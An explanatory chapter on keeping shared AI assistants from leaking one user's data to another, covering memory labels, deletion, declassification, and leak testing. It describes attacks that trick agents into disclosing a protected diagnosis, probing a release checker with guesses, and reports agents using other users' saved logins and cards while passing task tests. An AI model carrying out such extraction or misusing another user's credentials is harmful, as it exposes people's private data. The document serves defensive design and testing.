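A label can be lost when the assistant writes a note, because a model that extracts facts from a chat usually returns only the text, without recording who owns it. The private detail tends to remain in the note. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, planted secrets such as door codes in long conversations and had language models write memories from them. A model with 7 billion parameters copied 60 of the 71 secrets exactly into new memories.

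On Friday the assistant summarises the week. The summary may include Ben's appointment but omit that he mentioned it in private. It may also make a claim sound more authoritative than its source, which *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) calls authority collapse. For example, Ben might guess that the client would accept a 10% rise, and the summary might record the rise as agreed.

Merging duplicate notes can also lose labels. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes software that rebuilt each merged entry's metadata from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else, including a tag that another team relied on. The developers now have an automated test that fails if a merge loses this information.

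A merge can also make a label too strict. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) ran six models as a back-office assistant through 60 simulated sessions. The software marked users' statements as trusted and notes from outside documents as untrusted, and untrusted notes expired after 20 sessions. A merged note took the lowest trust and earliest expiry of its parts. If a user confirmed a supplier's account number and the software merged that answer with the supplier's email, the answer became untrusted and later expired, so the assistant had to ask again.

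When the models could see these labels but the labels were not enforced, the share of requests completed correctly without involving the user fell by up to 30 percentage points, even with no attacker. A version that enforced the labels and never merged trusted notes with untrusted ones lost 3 to 14 points. Reader sets have the same problem. If the software merges Thursday's calendar entry with Ben's private note, the result has the reader set {Ben}, and Ana can no longer use an entry she could read before. Merging only notes with the same label is safer.

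When the assistant later retrieves a note, the audience rule can check only the label still attached to it, so an unlabeled note about an appointment may be treated as public.

### Why a summary cannot be checked fact by fact

The software can check ten notes separately before the assistant summarises them, but a single sentence in the summary may depend on several notes. For example, "We can hire one junior engineer once the client pays" draws on both the salary and the price, and deleting either figure would not separate them. A note can also affect what the model leaves out.

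Ameur and colleagues therefore apply the safe rule to memory, so everything in the model's context counts as a source of a new memory. They prove that under this rule, any memory not descended from a given source is independent of that source's content, provided the original sources are independent of each other. They also tested a looser rule that records only the three items most similar to the new memory. After they deleted the 71 planted secrets and everything recorded as derived from them, the topics of 13 secrets were still readable under the looser rule and none were under the safe rule.

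The safe rule makes summaries hard to share, because a reader needs permission for every item behind them. If a user may read each of ten items with independent probability 0.8, the probability for the summary is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11.

This user can read eight of the ten items on average but will usually be refused the summary. For an audience of three such users, all 30 permissions must hold, which has a probability of 0.8³⁰, or about 1 in 800.

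Real permissions are rarely independent. If all ten notes come from one channel, a user can probably read either all of them or none, and the probability stays at 0.8. Summarising fewer notes also raises the probability, to 0.41 for four notes with independent permissions.

*AgentKernel* (2026) proposes a less restrictive method. It splits a conversation into segments, identifies which ones support each new memory, and looks for the least restrictive label that those segments allow. As with the permissive method of Siddiqui and colleagues, the new label is safe only if the model then regenerates the memory from the supporting segments alone.

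### Three ways to keep summaries

The firm can write a summary for each audience, write one for each person, or store only the original notes and summarise them on demand.

| Choice | At Ana's firm | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One per audience | Separate summaries for notes open to {Ana, Chen}, {Ben}, {Ben, Chen} and everyone | Cannot connect facts with different reader sets |
| One per person | Chen's summary combines the salary, the calendar and the price | Often unusable once someone else joins |
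| Rebuilt on demand | The model reads only the notes that everyone present may read | Takes a model call each time, and the wording may vary |

Summaries for each audience suit a busy channel where the same people talk every day. Chen can learn whether the client's price covers the new salary only from a personal summary or one written on demand. Rebuilding summaries on demand also makes permission changes easy to apply, because there is no old summary to correct.

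Liu's system uses the first method when it can keep the sources separate. When it cannot divide a text, it limits the text's audience to the intersection of its sources' audiences. If the record of sources is incomplete, the system withholds the text. In a small test with eight derived memories, the intersection rule kept all eight available to people entitled to them, while suppressing every derived memory kept none available.

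### Contamination without an attacker

Reader sets do not prevent contamination, which Yang and colleagues measured with paired runs in *No Attacker Needed*. They ran one user's task with clean shared state, then again after adding another user's harmless exchange, using only tasks that succeeded in the clean state. They wrote 34 such exchanges, matched each with up to three later tasks, and ran every pair three times with GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

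The experiments covered two designs. EHRAgent answers questions about hospital records by writing database code, and saves each question and its code as an example for later users. MURMUR simulates a Slack workspace in which the assistant sees everyone's past conversations. In a second set of runs, a language model removed personal preferences, local definitions and formatting rules from each exchange before it was stored.

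| Dataset | What users share | Contaminated runs | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | Conversation | 57% | 6% |
| eICU hospital records | Questions and code | 71% | 33% |
| MIMIC-III hospital records | Questions and code | 60% | 41% |

In one Slack case, a user agreed with the assistant that the #general channel was only for official announcements. Another user later asked it to post a survey in the channel with the most members, which was #general. The assistant posted it in #random instead, which halved the survey's reach. Cleaning worked well here because the convention existed only as text, so the assistant could no longer follow it once the cleaner removed the sentence.

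Stored code is harder to clean because one user's convention can remain in the code after it has been removed from the stored question. One user wanted only the size of the change in a patient's respiration readings, so the agent wrote code that subtracted the lowest reading from the highest instead of the first from the last. The cleaner removed the user's special request but kept the code, so the record looked like a general solution. A later user who asked for the ordinary change got 26 instead of −1.

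A filter could in principle find a convention that sits in one command, such as rounding, but a working method that shapes the whole program has no single line to remove. Cleaning reduced this second kind of contamination on MIMIC-III only from 44% to 41%. Yang and colleagues suggest writing new code from the cleaned question instead of reusing the old code. This matters most where nobody would notice the mistake, as on eICU, where nearly all the failures before cleaning were confident wrong answers rather than error messages.

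The high rates depend partly on the setup. EHRAgent's memory held only five records, and it retrieved four of them. The researchers also chose later tasks that resembled the earlier exchange. The experiment therefore shows what happens once the assistant retrieves someone else's convention, but it doesn't measure how often that would happen in an office. A firm can reduce the risk by recording whom a convention applies to. For example, "Ben wants prices without tax" is less likely to mislead the assistant than "prices exclude tax".

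### Naming the owner of a credential

*Whose Credential Is It?* tested how much such wording matters when the stored text is a login. Its shared store very often put another user's credential in the context, but agents seldom used it. When notes were retrieved in the ordinary way, DeepSeek Flash acted in another person's account in 0 or 3 of 60 runs, depending on the wording, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 0 of 30.

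The researchers then created a harder case in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users. They replaced one of the requester's logins with another user's valid login and presented it as a record from the requester's own sessions, without naming its owner. Seven models each attempted 35 tasks. Depending on the model, they acted in the wrong account in 28 to 33 runs and changed data there in 4 to 15.

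The researchers compared notes that were identical except that one version said whose session the login came from. Across 305 pairs of runs, naming the owner reduced misuse from 92 cases to 1. The effect remained when usernames were phone numbers, so the models were not simply matching a name to a username.

The form of the label mattered too. A tag at the end of the line stopped all misuse by Grok 4.7, but DeepSeek Flash still misused the login in 23 of 35 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28. Adding an instruction to use only the requester's credentials reduced DeepSeek's misuse from 31 runs to 13, but Sonnet's only from 31 to 25.

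Checking only whether a task succeeded can miss harm to another user. In one run, DeepSeek bought the requested earbuds with another user's saved card and passed all nine of the task's tests. Writing an owner's name on a login doesn't control access to it. When the researchers wrote the requester's name on someone else's login, misuse rose to as many as 32 of 35 runs. The software should therefore take the owner from the authenticated session and still keep credentials in separate stores. When memory held correct logins, notes that named owners also reduced completed tasks by 3 to 5 per model.

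### What sharing gains

Giving each person a separate memory would prevent most of these failures, but the assistant would have to learn the same procedure separately for each user. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured what users gain by sharing. Its system, ShareMem, shares procedures but keeps preferences private. Ben's assistant might learn from Chen's how to file an expense claim, then look up Ben's own preference for the report's format.

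They compared ShareMem with the same system without sharing, using four language models.

| Benchmark | Measure | Gain, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web, using websites | Correct steps | 2.35 to 4.10 |
| VitaBench 2.0, delivery, shopping and travel | Average task success | 1.25 to 2.46 |
| MemoryCode, coding over many sessions | Coding score | 0.16 to 2.91 |

The gains are modest and depend on the information each user's assistant already has. In a further Mind2Web test, sharing added 4.10 points when users had no experience of the task's website and 1.30 when they had such experience for about half the tasks. It made no real difference (−0.13) when they had it for nearly all tasks. The main Mind2Web comparison used the first condition, which favours sharing.

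Sharing preferences as well led to lower average scores than ShareMem with every model on both benchmarks that included preferences. Agents sometimes applied another user's preference despite a label identifying its source and instructions not to do so. A firm therefore has little reason to pool preferences.

Shared procedures still need reader sets. ShareMem instructs a model to replace personal details with general terms before sharing, and the model may miss some. Hu and colleagues measured task success but did not measure disclosure. A procedure can also be revealing even if it contains no names, as in Bhattarai and Vu's example of the research group's playbook.

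### Deleting a fact and what came from it

If Ben asks the assistant to forget his appointment, deleting his message still leaves the appointment in the saved note, Friday's summary and the search index. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) tested five commercial agents in about 3,800 conversations, and all five still revealed some information after deletion. *MemLeak* (2026), which is separate from Mudgal and colleagues' experiments of the same name, tested whether deleted facts could be reconstructed from a user's remaining data. They could be reconstructed from the remaining texts in 18.3% of cases and from the remaining images in 12.0%. Ameur and colleagues also found that the delete command in mem0, an open-source memory program, copied the deleted text into a history table.

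Their own system, LinEra, makes copies unreadable without having to find them. It encrypts each derived memory d with a key computed from the keys of all its sources, p₁ to pₘ:

key(d) = H(key(p₁), …, key(pₘ), r).

H is a function that nobody can practically reverse, and r is a secret value specific to d. The keys of the original messages come from a master secret. To forget a message, the software replaces the master secret with a version that yields every original key except that message's. Nobody can then compute the key of anything derived from the message, even if it is stored in an old backup.

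Ameur and colleagues tested this with the 71 planted secrets, assuming an attacker who had every file and the current keys. After ordinary deletion, the attacker could recover 70 of them. Encrypting each memory with an unrelated key still left 67 recoverable, because the model had copied those secrets into other memories. With LinEra, the attacker recovered none.

The method also erases summaries that did not use the deleted message but whose writer had seen it. If users delete a random share p of messages, a memory written from f messages survives with probability of about

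(1 − p)ᶠ.

The arithmetic is the same as for permission to read a summary. When users delete 1% of messages, a memory based on 100 messages has a 37% chance of surviving, and one based on four has a 96% chance. In the experiment, deleting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it wrote notes from four messages at a time. Notes from short passages also led to better answers.

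The assistant can rewrite lost summaries from the messages that remain, using one model call for each affected session. In a test with Llama 3.2, deletion lowered the question-answering score from 28.5 to 16.1, and rewriting raised it to 26.9.

Deleting a memory cannot remove the fact from another message where Ben repeated it, or from anywhere outside the firm that the assistant has already sent it. A disclosure history like GAAP's would at least show which services received it. Restoring a backup can also bring deleted memories back, so Lin and colleagues require the software to apply all deletions and permission changes made since the backup to the restored copy.

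### When permissions change

A change of permission affects only some readers. If Ben leaves the client project, the price is still valid for Chen, so the software should withhold the summary from Ben without erasing it. The simplest way to do this, similar to Rezazadeh and colleagues' approach, is to check the sources of the summary against current permissions each time the assistant retrieves the summary. The assistant can then write Ben a new summary from the notes he may still read.

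Extending permission needs more care. Suppose Ana lets Ben read the planned salary. If the software recalculates every reader set, Ben can also open the project estimate, which combines the salary with the client's price. Ana may not have considered what else the estimate reveals. In Liu's system, her permission would apply only to the salary note, not to existing or future summaries that draw on it. That is the better default for a single exception. When someone joins the personnel department and needs all its records, recalculating the reader sets would save Ana from approving each summary separately.

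## Releasing information on purpose

Ben still can't send his invitation, because the hour depends on his private appointments. If nobody could loosen a label, label creep would leave the assistant with almost nothing to send. Askarov and Myers (2011) call noninterference too rigid in practice, since useful systems have to release some secret information on purpose. Sabelfeld and Sands (2009), in *Declassification*, describe a database that publishes the average of confidential salaries and a seller that releases information after the buyer has paid. In both cases, someone might use the release to extract more than its designers intended.

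### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands classify release policies by what information the system releases, who releases it, where in the system this happens, and when. For Ben's appointments, the firm might decide:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What? | Whether Ben is free at one stated working hour |
| Who? | Ben, who owns the appointments |
| Where? | One function in the calendar software |
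| When? | While someone is arranging a meeting that Ben has agreed to attend |

A policy that doesn't answer one of these questions can fail. Suppose a shop may reveal up to four digits of a customer's card number for each purchase. This policy limits what the shop reveals but not who picks the digits. In Sabelfeld and Sands' example, an attacker asks for different digits each time and eventually learns the whole number. For a 16-digit number, that takes four purchases.

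Researchers can define "what" exactly by relaxing noninterference. Let f(s) be the fact that the firm has agreed to release when the system starts in state s. A program C releases nothing more if

for all s₁ =_L s₂, f(s₁) = f(s₂) implies C(s₁) ≈_L C(s₂).

This is the earlier test with two runs, restricted to secrets that agree on the released fact. Here f is whether Ben is free on Thursday at two. One version of his calendar might have a hospital appointment on Thursday at ten, and another a job interview on Friday. He is free on Thursday at two in both, so Ana must see the same thing in both. If the invitation includes "after Ben's appointment" in only one run, the assistant has released too much. In a version called delimited release, programmers mark the permitted facts in the program.

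Sabelfeld and Sands use encryption to illustrate a weakness in this definition. Different salaries normally have different encrypted forms, so two salaries with the same encrypted form must be equal. If the firm approves releasing the encrypted form, the definition therefore also allows the program to print the salary itself. The policy has to specify where the release may happen as well as what it may reveal.

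Sabelfeld and Sands also propose four checks for any definition of safe release. A program that releases nothing should have to satisfy ordinary noninterference. Adding a permission should not make a secure program insecure, and rewriting a program without changing its behaviour should not change the verdict. Finally, a permitted release must not hide another leak. The last check matters a great deal for an assistant, because one message can contain both the hour of an appointment, which Ben agreed to share, and the reason for it, which he did not.

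### Keeping control away from the attacker

Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust Declassification*, introduced a rule for systems that an attacker can influence. The attacker may see what the system releases but may not affect what it releases or whether it does so. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic (2006), in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, explain the rule with a short program, in which y is public and z is secret:

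```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

An attacker who can change x controls whether the release happens, and one who can change z, perhaps by getting another secret copied into it, controls what the program releases. If the attacker can change neither, the release is robust, and the attacker learns no more by interfering with the system than by watching it. The firm then only has to check that the releases are right when nobody interferes.

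Suppose the assistant will tell any employee whether a colleague is free at a given hour. Ben asks it to put a private entry in Ana's calendar for Thursday at two if the planned salary is above 80,000. He then asks whether Ana is free at that time. The release was meant to reveal Ana's availability, but Ben has used it to learn whether the salary is above 80,000. The firm could prevent this by applying the release only to entries that Ana made herself.

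Strict robustness would also stop Ana from asking about an hour of her choice, because her choice affects what the assistant reveals about Ben. Myers and colleagues therefore allow endorsement, in which a program explicitly treats an untrusted input as trusted. The calendar software could endorse Ana's hour after checking that it falls within working hours in the next two weeks. Ana could then ask about any of those hours but could not ask a different kind of question, such as where Ben will be.

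### Releasing one free hour

The assistant can now complete the scheduling task in four steps:

1. The planning model reads the office calendar, but not Ben's appointments, and proposes Thursday at two.
2. Fixed code looks up that hour in Ben's appointments and returns only "yes" or "no".
3. With Ben's permission, the code gives the answer the reader set {Ana, Ben, Chen}.
4. If the answer is yes, the invitation depends only on the office calendar and an answer that everyone may read, so the software sends it.

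Having the model propose the hour first limits what Ana can learn about Ben's appointments. If the assistant had read his appointments and picked his earliest free hour, Ana could infer that he was busy at every earlier hour that the office calendar showed as open. With eight possible hours there are nine outcomes, one for each hour and one for no free hour, so the result could reveal up to log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. An answer about one stated hour reveals at most one bit.

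If Ben is busy on Thursday at two, the assistant has to try another hour, and the fact that he was busy also counts as released information. It counts even if Ana sees only the final invitation, because she may know the order in which the software tries the hours.

### Counting the answers

A yes-or-no answer reveals less than a bit on average when one answer is likelier than the other. If Ben is busy with probability p, the average is

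H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If he is busy for a quarter of his hours, each answer reveals about 0.81 bits.

These small amounts add up. A week of five eight-hour days has 40 hours and about 1.1 trillion possible patterns of free and busy time. Ana can find Ben's pattern by asking 40 questions, one for each hour. The firm can prevent this by setting a budget for the number of answers she gets. Since k yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2ᵏ cases, a budget of five separates the possible calendars into at most 32 groups and leaves at least 35 hours that Ana can't ask about.

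Five answers would do much more to expose a salary. If the planned salary could be any of 64 amounts, five well-chosen yes-or-no questions would leave two possibilities, and a sixth would identify the amount. The budget therefore has to suit the secret. Ben's calendar can have a new budget each week because each week brings new appointments, but the budget for a salary that stays the same should not be renewed.

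The firm should also limit the total number of answers about each secret, whoever asks. If Ana and Chen may each ask 20 questions about Ben's week, they can combine the answers and recover all of it. Refusals that depend on the secret count as answers too, so when the budget runs out, the assistant has to refuse in the same way whatever the next answer would have been.

Bits measure how much the assistant reveals but not how much harm the disclosure does. "Is Ben's appointment at the cancer clinic?" also has a one-bit answer. A budget in bits is useful only with a limit on which questions people may ask.

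### Fixed code and its limits

The advantage of using fixed code to control which releases are allowed is that it can return only an approved form. The calendar function, for example, cannot return the word "hospital", however cleverly Ana words her request.

Approved forms can still reveal too much in combination. Suppose the code publishes the average salary of the engineering team. Four engineers earn 60,000 on average, and after a fifth joins, the average is 62,400. Anyone who has seen both figures can work out the new engineer's salary:

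5 × 62,400 − 4 × 60,000 = 72,000.

The code therefore has to account for earlier releases, for instance by refusing to publish a new average when only one person has joined or left.

Fixed code also can't handle requests nobody anticipated. Ben might ask whether the team could take on a second project in the spring. A helpful answer could draw on the salary and a colleague's planned hours, but the firm probably hasn't written a function for that question. The assistant then has to refuse or let someone else decide.

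### Asking a person

The owner of the information can consider circumstances that a programmer didn't foresee, but people often share more than necessary. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2026), Wu, Yang and colleagues recruited 205 people in the United States to help train an imaginary personal assistant. Participants answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools such as a travel booking service. They could allow sharing once, refuse it once, always allow it, or never allow it. In five of the questions, the assistant also asked for data it didn't need.

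Participants chose "always share" for 56% of the data requested for entertainment but only 22% of the data requested for finance. They were also more cautious with sensitive items such as Social Security numbers, and older participants gave fewer permanent permissions. Nobody made the appropriate choice every time, and only 3% never shared anything unnecessary. When participants wrongly believed that the assistant needed an item, they shared it about 78% of the time.

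Wu and colleagues then built a system to predict these decisions. It used a language model, which was given each person's earlier answers, a description of the person, and predictions based on people who had made similar choices. The system was right 85.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when it decided only the requests it was most confident about, but these were about 26% of the total, and a person would still have to decide the rest.

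A program that always allowed sharing would have been right in 69% of the test decisions, because that is how often participants had allowed it. Without any earlier answers from the person, the predictor was slightly less accurate, at 66.9%, but answers to between one and four questions raised its accuracy to 77.7%. At full coverage, it approved 15.2% of the requests that participants had refused. It was right only 63.6% of the time about employment details, which a firm would particularly want to protect. The test also left out every case in which participants wanted the assistant to ask again, and these are probably harder to predict.

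Wu and colleagues want to automate permissions because frequent prompts tire people, who then approve requests without reading them. They base this claim on earlier research on phones and computers and didn't measure it in their own study. But if the predictor handles only a quarter of requests, people will still see most of the prompts. A firm can probably avoid more prompts by using fixed code for common requests and letting owners approve a kind of release once, such as Ben's free hours for the next month. When the assistant has to ask, it should show the owner the exact text and everyone who would receive it.

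Predicting that someone would share their data also isn't consent. Participants in the study decided about their own data, whereas a shared assistant might predict that Ana would let Ben see her salary. If the predictor learned from other employees' choices, those employees, possibly including Ben, could influence whether the assistant released it. Robust declassification is meant to prevent that kind of influence.

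### Letting a model judge

A language model can judge whether sending a draft would respect the norms of the setting, as contextual integrity requires, even when no rule covers that draft. But the person who wants the information often controls part of what the model reads. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this problem in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, using agents instructed to check who was asking and to get the owner's consent. In their main example, Jane's agent has access to Mark's mental-health diagnosis, and his former wife Emily wants to learn it.

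Forging Mark's consent seldom worked. Across the test scenarios, it obtained only 1.9% of the sensitive items. Three other attacks did much better because they didn't look like requests for information:

- Emily asks the agent to fill in its part of a shared document. This kind of attack obtained 52.2% of the items.
- Emily supplies a mixture of true and false statements about Mark and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. This obtained 75.6%.
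- Emily sends a message telling the agent to reply only "completed", while a shared page tells it to write the details there. This obtained 43.8%.

When the agent cleans up Emily's list, it discloses facts without writing them down. Its choice to keep or delete each entry reveals the answer to a yes-or-no question, so cleaning up a list of ten entries can reveal up to ten bits at once.

Shim and colleagues developed FlowSeal, a defence that takes the final decision about releasing information away from the agent. Ordinary software keeps a register of protected records and their owners, and intercepts every attempt to write or share something. If the recipient lacks permission for records that the agent may have used, the software sends those records and the proposed output to a separate language model, which doesn't see the conversation and answers only SAFE or BLOCKED. The agent can also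 ask the owner for permission.

The proof shows that nothing derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly answers SAFE. It is short because it leaves out most of the difficulty, which is making sure the checker doesn't make that mistake. The register must also be complete. In one failed test, the agent disclosed a health detail that was missing from the register.

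The table shows how much the result depends on the checker. The leak rates are for the shared-document attack, and the last column comes from a separate set of harmless tasks.

| Defence | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 52.2% | 44.7% |
| FlowSeal | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| FlowSeal, always blocking instead of checking | 1.3% | 0% |
| FlowSeal, always allowing instead of checking | 24.9% | 79.4% |

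Across eight attacks, FlowSeal leaked 0% to 3.3% of the items. The rival defence that completed the most harmless tasks (75.9%) leaked 13% to 55% of the items under the three new attacks. Shim and colleagues also tested FlowSeal with real Gmail and Notion accounts, where the list-cleaning attack obtained nothing. The same attack had obtained 34.7% of the items against another model-based check, whose advice the agent could ignore.

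FlowSeal also prevented a lot of legitimate sharing. When the researchers told owners to consent if asked, it delivered 32.7% of the information that recipients should have received, compared with 61% to 86% for four other defences. Its agent asked for consent less often. The zero in the table is partly a result of the test, in which every recipient was unknown and owners ignored all requests for permission.

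The checker sometimes misses paraphrases and facts inside longer sentences, and it sometimes blocks harmless text that only mentions a record. It examines one output at a time, so an attacker might split a fact among several messages that each look safe. Shim and colleagues cite Anosy, a tool that tracks what an observer has learned from successive releases, but FlowSeal does not track this. An agent can also reword a blocked draft and try again, which gives the checker another chance to make a mistake. In one run, the checker passed a vague rewrite when the agent submitted it for review, then blocked the same rewrite when the agent tried to post it.

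Attackers can also repeat their attempts. The list-cleaning attack leaked something in 2.4% of runs against FlowSeal, so 30 independent attempts would probably produce at least one leak. The tests also excluded prompt injection. The checker doesn't see Emily's messages, but she can influence what the agent proposes to write and might get the agent to include an instruction to the checker.

The checker's verdict can reveal protected information even when it is correct. Ben could ask the assistant to post "The new salary is 72,000" in the team channel, then try other figures. If the checker blocks only the true figure, the block confirms it. The checker therefore has to treat right and wrong guesses alike, and FlowSeal instructs it to block anything that confirms or denies a protected fact.

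### A different version for each reader

Blocking a whole message can be wasteful if only one figure in it is private. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, describe a system called RECONS that edits a message according to who will receive it. They built it for groups of agents that pass information to each other while working on a task. It has three stages:

1. *Detect.* Text patterns, a program that recognises names and similar items, and a language model look for protected values.
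2. *Decide.* A rule checks whether this recipient may have each value. Where the software can't identify the recipient, it uses a general rule for that type of data.
3. *Transform.* The software encrypts an unauthorised account number in a form that still looks like an account number, replaces a name with a pseudonym, or has a model rewrite sensitive prose. If none of these works, it deletes the value.

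The main test used 405 scenarios, each with six arrangements of agents. Without protection, unauthorised recipients could read 96.7% of the values that should have been hidden.

| Method | Values still readable without authorisation | Authorised values kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio, a standard privacy filter | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Deleting every detected value | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

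RECONS leaked about as much as deletion but kept far more of what recipients were entitled to read. However, the last column is based on 303 cases from only 10 scenarios. In the same test, a simpler version that allowed or hid each type of data regardless of the recipient leaked 29.81% and kept every authorised value. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that checking the recipient explains RECONS's advantage over deletion.

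Nearly three in ten protected values still got through. In 95.5% of these cases the system had failed to detect the value, so better rules about recipients would not help. Information whose sensitivity depends on its meaning, such as a diagnosis or a legal strategy, got through 55.7% of the time. Such information is also hard to rewrite. When a model changed "pending harassment lawsuit" to "pending legal matter", the system's own check still counted the new wording as a disclosure.

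Ogundoyin and Ikram also found that agents disclosed protected values in 25.9% of turns in which another agent asked them to confirm or deny a specific value, compared with 0.9% to 2.7% for other kinds of turn. A limit on yes-or-no questions could therefore be useful between agents as well as between people.

The assistant can avoid this editing for a new project update by writing each person's version from permitted sources, as it can with summaries. Editing is more useful for text that already exists, such as a message Chen wrote and now wants to forward.

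### Rules or judgement

FlowSeal's results show why builders disagree about who should decide what to release. When a rule blocked everything uncertain, the agent leaked very little but completed no tasks. The agent could complete tasks when a model decided instead, but the guarantee against leaks was then only as reliable as that model's judgment. The error rate was also measured on known attacks, and people who want the information will look for new ones.

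A firm can avoid much of this problem by letting the model block a release but not approve one. Fixed code or the owner gives permission, and the model then checks the text for anything the permission did not cover. If the model misses something, the firm is no worse off than it would be without the check. Blocking too much delays messages, and the firm still has to keep a block from revealing the secret. This works only if the approved forms cover most everyday sharing and owners answer the remaining requests promptly.

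Some requests will still fall outside the approved forms when the owner is away. Letting the model approve these is reasonable for information the firm could tolerate leaking occasionally, such as a team meeting's agenda. It is a poor choice for the planned salary, because Ben can keep asking and the firm can't take back an answer.

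## Testing for leaks between users

Even if the firm sets its release rules carefully, one wrong label or missing filter can let Ben's data reach Ana, so the firm has to test the whole assistant. It can use the two-run comparison behind noninterference: run the assistant twice, changing only one person's secret, and check whether anything changes for someone who isn't allowed to know that secret.

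### A paired test

Suppose the firm wants to know whether Ben's private sessions affect what Ana sees. A tester can take five steps:

1. *Plant a fact.* In a private session, an account standing in for Ben tells the assistant that he has an appointment at the Halden Clinic on Thursday at ten. The clinic's name is invented, so the model can't know it from training.
2. *Write other versions.* In a second version of the session, Ben has a job interview at that hour. In a third, he gives no reason. He is away at the same time in all three, because Ana may know that much.
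3. *Run the other user's task.* In a new session, an account standing in for Ana asks who can attend a design review on Thursday morning.
4. *Restore and repeat.* The tester returns the whole system to its saved starting state, including memory, files, search indexes and caches, and runs the versions many times in random order.
5. *Compare the records.* For every run, the software saves the exact context, the tool calls, the stored memory and everything Ana sees.

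The second version helps because removing a sentence also shortens the context, which alone can change the model's wording. The tester also needs to compare runs of the same version, because only differences between versions that exceed this ordinary variation suggest a leak.

Running the tests in random order prevents testers from mistaking an effect of their own procedure for a leak. Ogundoyin and Ikram compared 244 pairs of agent runs. The runs in each pair differed only in a private item, which no agent disclosed. At one stage of the task, a simple classifier could tell the two versions apart from the agents' behaviour 56.6% of the time, more often than chance would explain. But they traced the difference to the way they had produced the runs, and concluded that a definitive test needs random order or repeated runs of each scenario.

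Before trusting a test that finds no leaks, the tester should also cause a leak on purpose, for instance by switching off the audience check, and confirm that the test reports it.

### What each comparison can miss

The exact context is the best thing to compare first because ordinary software assembles it, so a few runs are usually enough. If Ana's contexts are identical in all three versions, apart from details such as timestamps, Ben's reason can't have reached the model through its input. If they differ, the model could have used the reason, but the difference doesn't show that it did. The tester has to save the context of every model call, since a tool may fetch Ben's note halfway through the task. This comparison misses anything that bypasses the context, such as a stored answer that the software returns without calling the model.

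Tool calls can disclose a fact even when the reply doesn't. For example, the assistant might search the web for the Halden Clinic's opening hours. The tester should compare which calls occur as well as their contents, because a secret can determine whether the assistant makes a call. The record of a call doesn't show what the tool does next, such as keeping a copy or notifying someone.

Checking stored memory can reveal a leak before it happens. If the assistant has saved the clinic's name in the team's notes, a later search may retrieve it. Comparing only the text of the notes would miss copies in a search index, and it would miss a note that has lost its reader set, because the text stays the same.

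The simplest way to check outputs is to search for the planted words, which the tester already knows. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) compares leak detectors that are given the secret with others that aren't. One of the latter looks only for words such as "password", "code" or "key", so it would flag a harmless remark about a key customer and miss a reply that contained only a door code.

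How many leaks a search for planted words misses depends on the test. In *PrivDrift* (2026), plain matching found leaks in 37.8% to 53.5% of conversations, and adding a language model as judge raised these figures by at most 1.1 percentage points. The test used standard questions meant to draw out the secret, which probably encouraged the assistants to copy it directly. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tests for sensitive conclusions that follow only from several tool results together. In one background review, GPT-5.4 only confirmed that the records matched, while Qwen3-32B also revealed that they pointed to custody and a court outcome. A search for words planted in a single record could miss that kind of leak.

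A secret can affect even unrelated text. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) put a password in the context and had models write numbers. With Qwen3-8B, a detector that scored the numbers using the same model picked the right password from five candidates 79.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Telling the model not to let the password affect the numbers reduced this to 60.0%, and warning it of a leakage audit reduced it to 44.0%. Exact copies remained at 2% to 4%, so a text search would have missed nearly all of this influence. The signal is hard to exploit, since scoring Qwen's numbers with a different model worked much less well. Still, once a secret is in the context, replies with no visible trace of it are weak evidence of noninterference.

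Judges that recognise paraphrases also make mistakes. The language-model judge in *AgentLeak* (2026) caught 92.6% of leaks and wrongly flagged 6.2% of harmless text. If 100 of 10,000 replies contained a leak, a judge with those error rates would catch about 93 of them and wrongly flag about 614 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in seven would be correct. Someone has to review the flags before the firm can report a leak rate.

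### Why memory must survive between sessions

An assistant can carry Ben's information into Ana's session only if its notes remain in storage between the two. If a test clears memory between sessions, an assistant that would otherwise repeat Ben's appointment to Ana every time gets the same perfect score as one that keeps their notes apart. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* observes that current benchmarks typically reset the agent in this way, so they cannot detect leaks across sessions.

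The tester still needs to start each trial from a clean state, or facts from one trial will turn up in the next. The reset should come before Ben's session, and nothing should be cleared after that until Ana's session has finished. The contamination experiments in *No Attacker Needed* depended on the same arrangement.

Some leaks occur only when something else happens between the two users' sessions. If the assistant writes a team summary every Friday, the tester should run that job after Ben's session and before Ana's, because the summary may lose the note's reader set. The tester should also try merging duplicates, restoring a backup and adding Ana to a channel between the two sessions.

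### PiSAs: appropriate to the task, permitted to the user

Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) used their benchmark, *PiSAs*, to measure leaks in systems that serve several users. They released it in July and revised it in October. It has 265 invented scenarios across nine tasks, such as scheduling meetings, assigning software work and deciding whether a patient can leave hospital.

Each piece of information has two annotations. One marks whether it is appropriate to use for the task, and the other marks which participants may have it. Both are needed because, for example, Ben may be allowed to know the client's price even though it does not belong in a meeting invitation.

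Gupta and colleagues compared three designs. In the first, a single agent serves all the users and can read everything. In the other two, one centralised and one decentralised, several agents must ask each other for information. The table gives results for tests without memory in which the agents had instructions to put privacy above all else. "Inappropriate" is the proportion of inappropriate facts that the system disclosed, and "wrong user" is the proportion of restricted facts that reached someone who should not have them.

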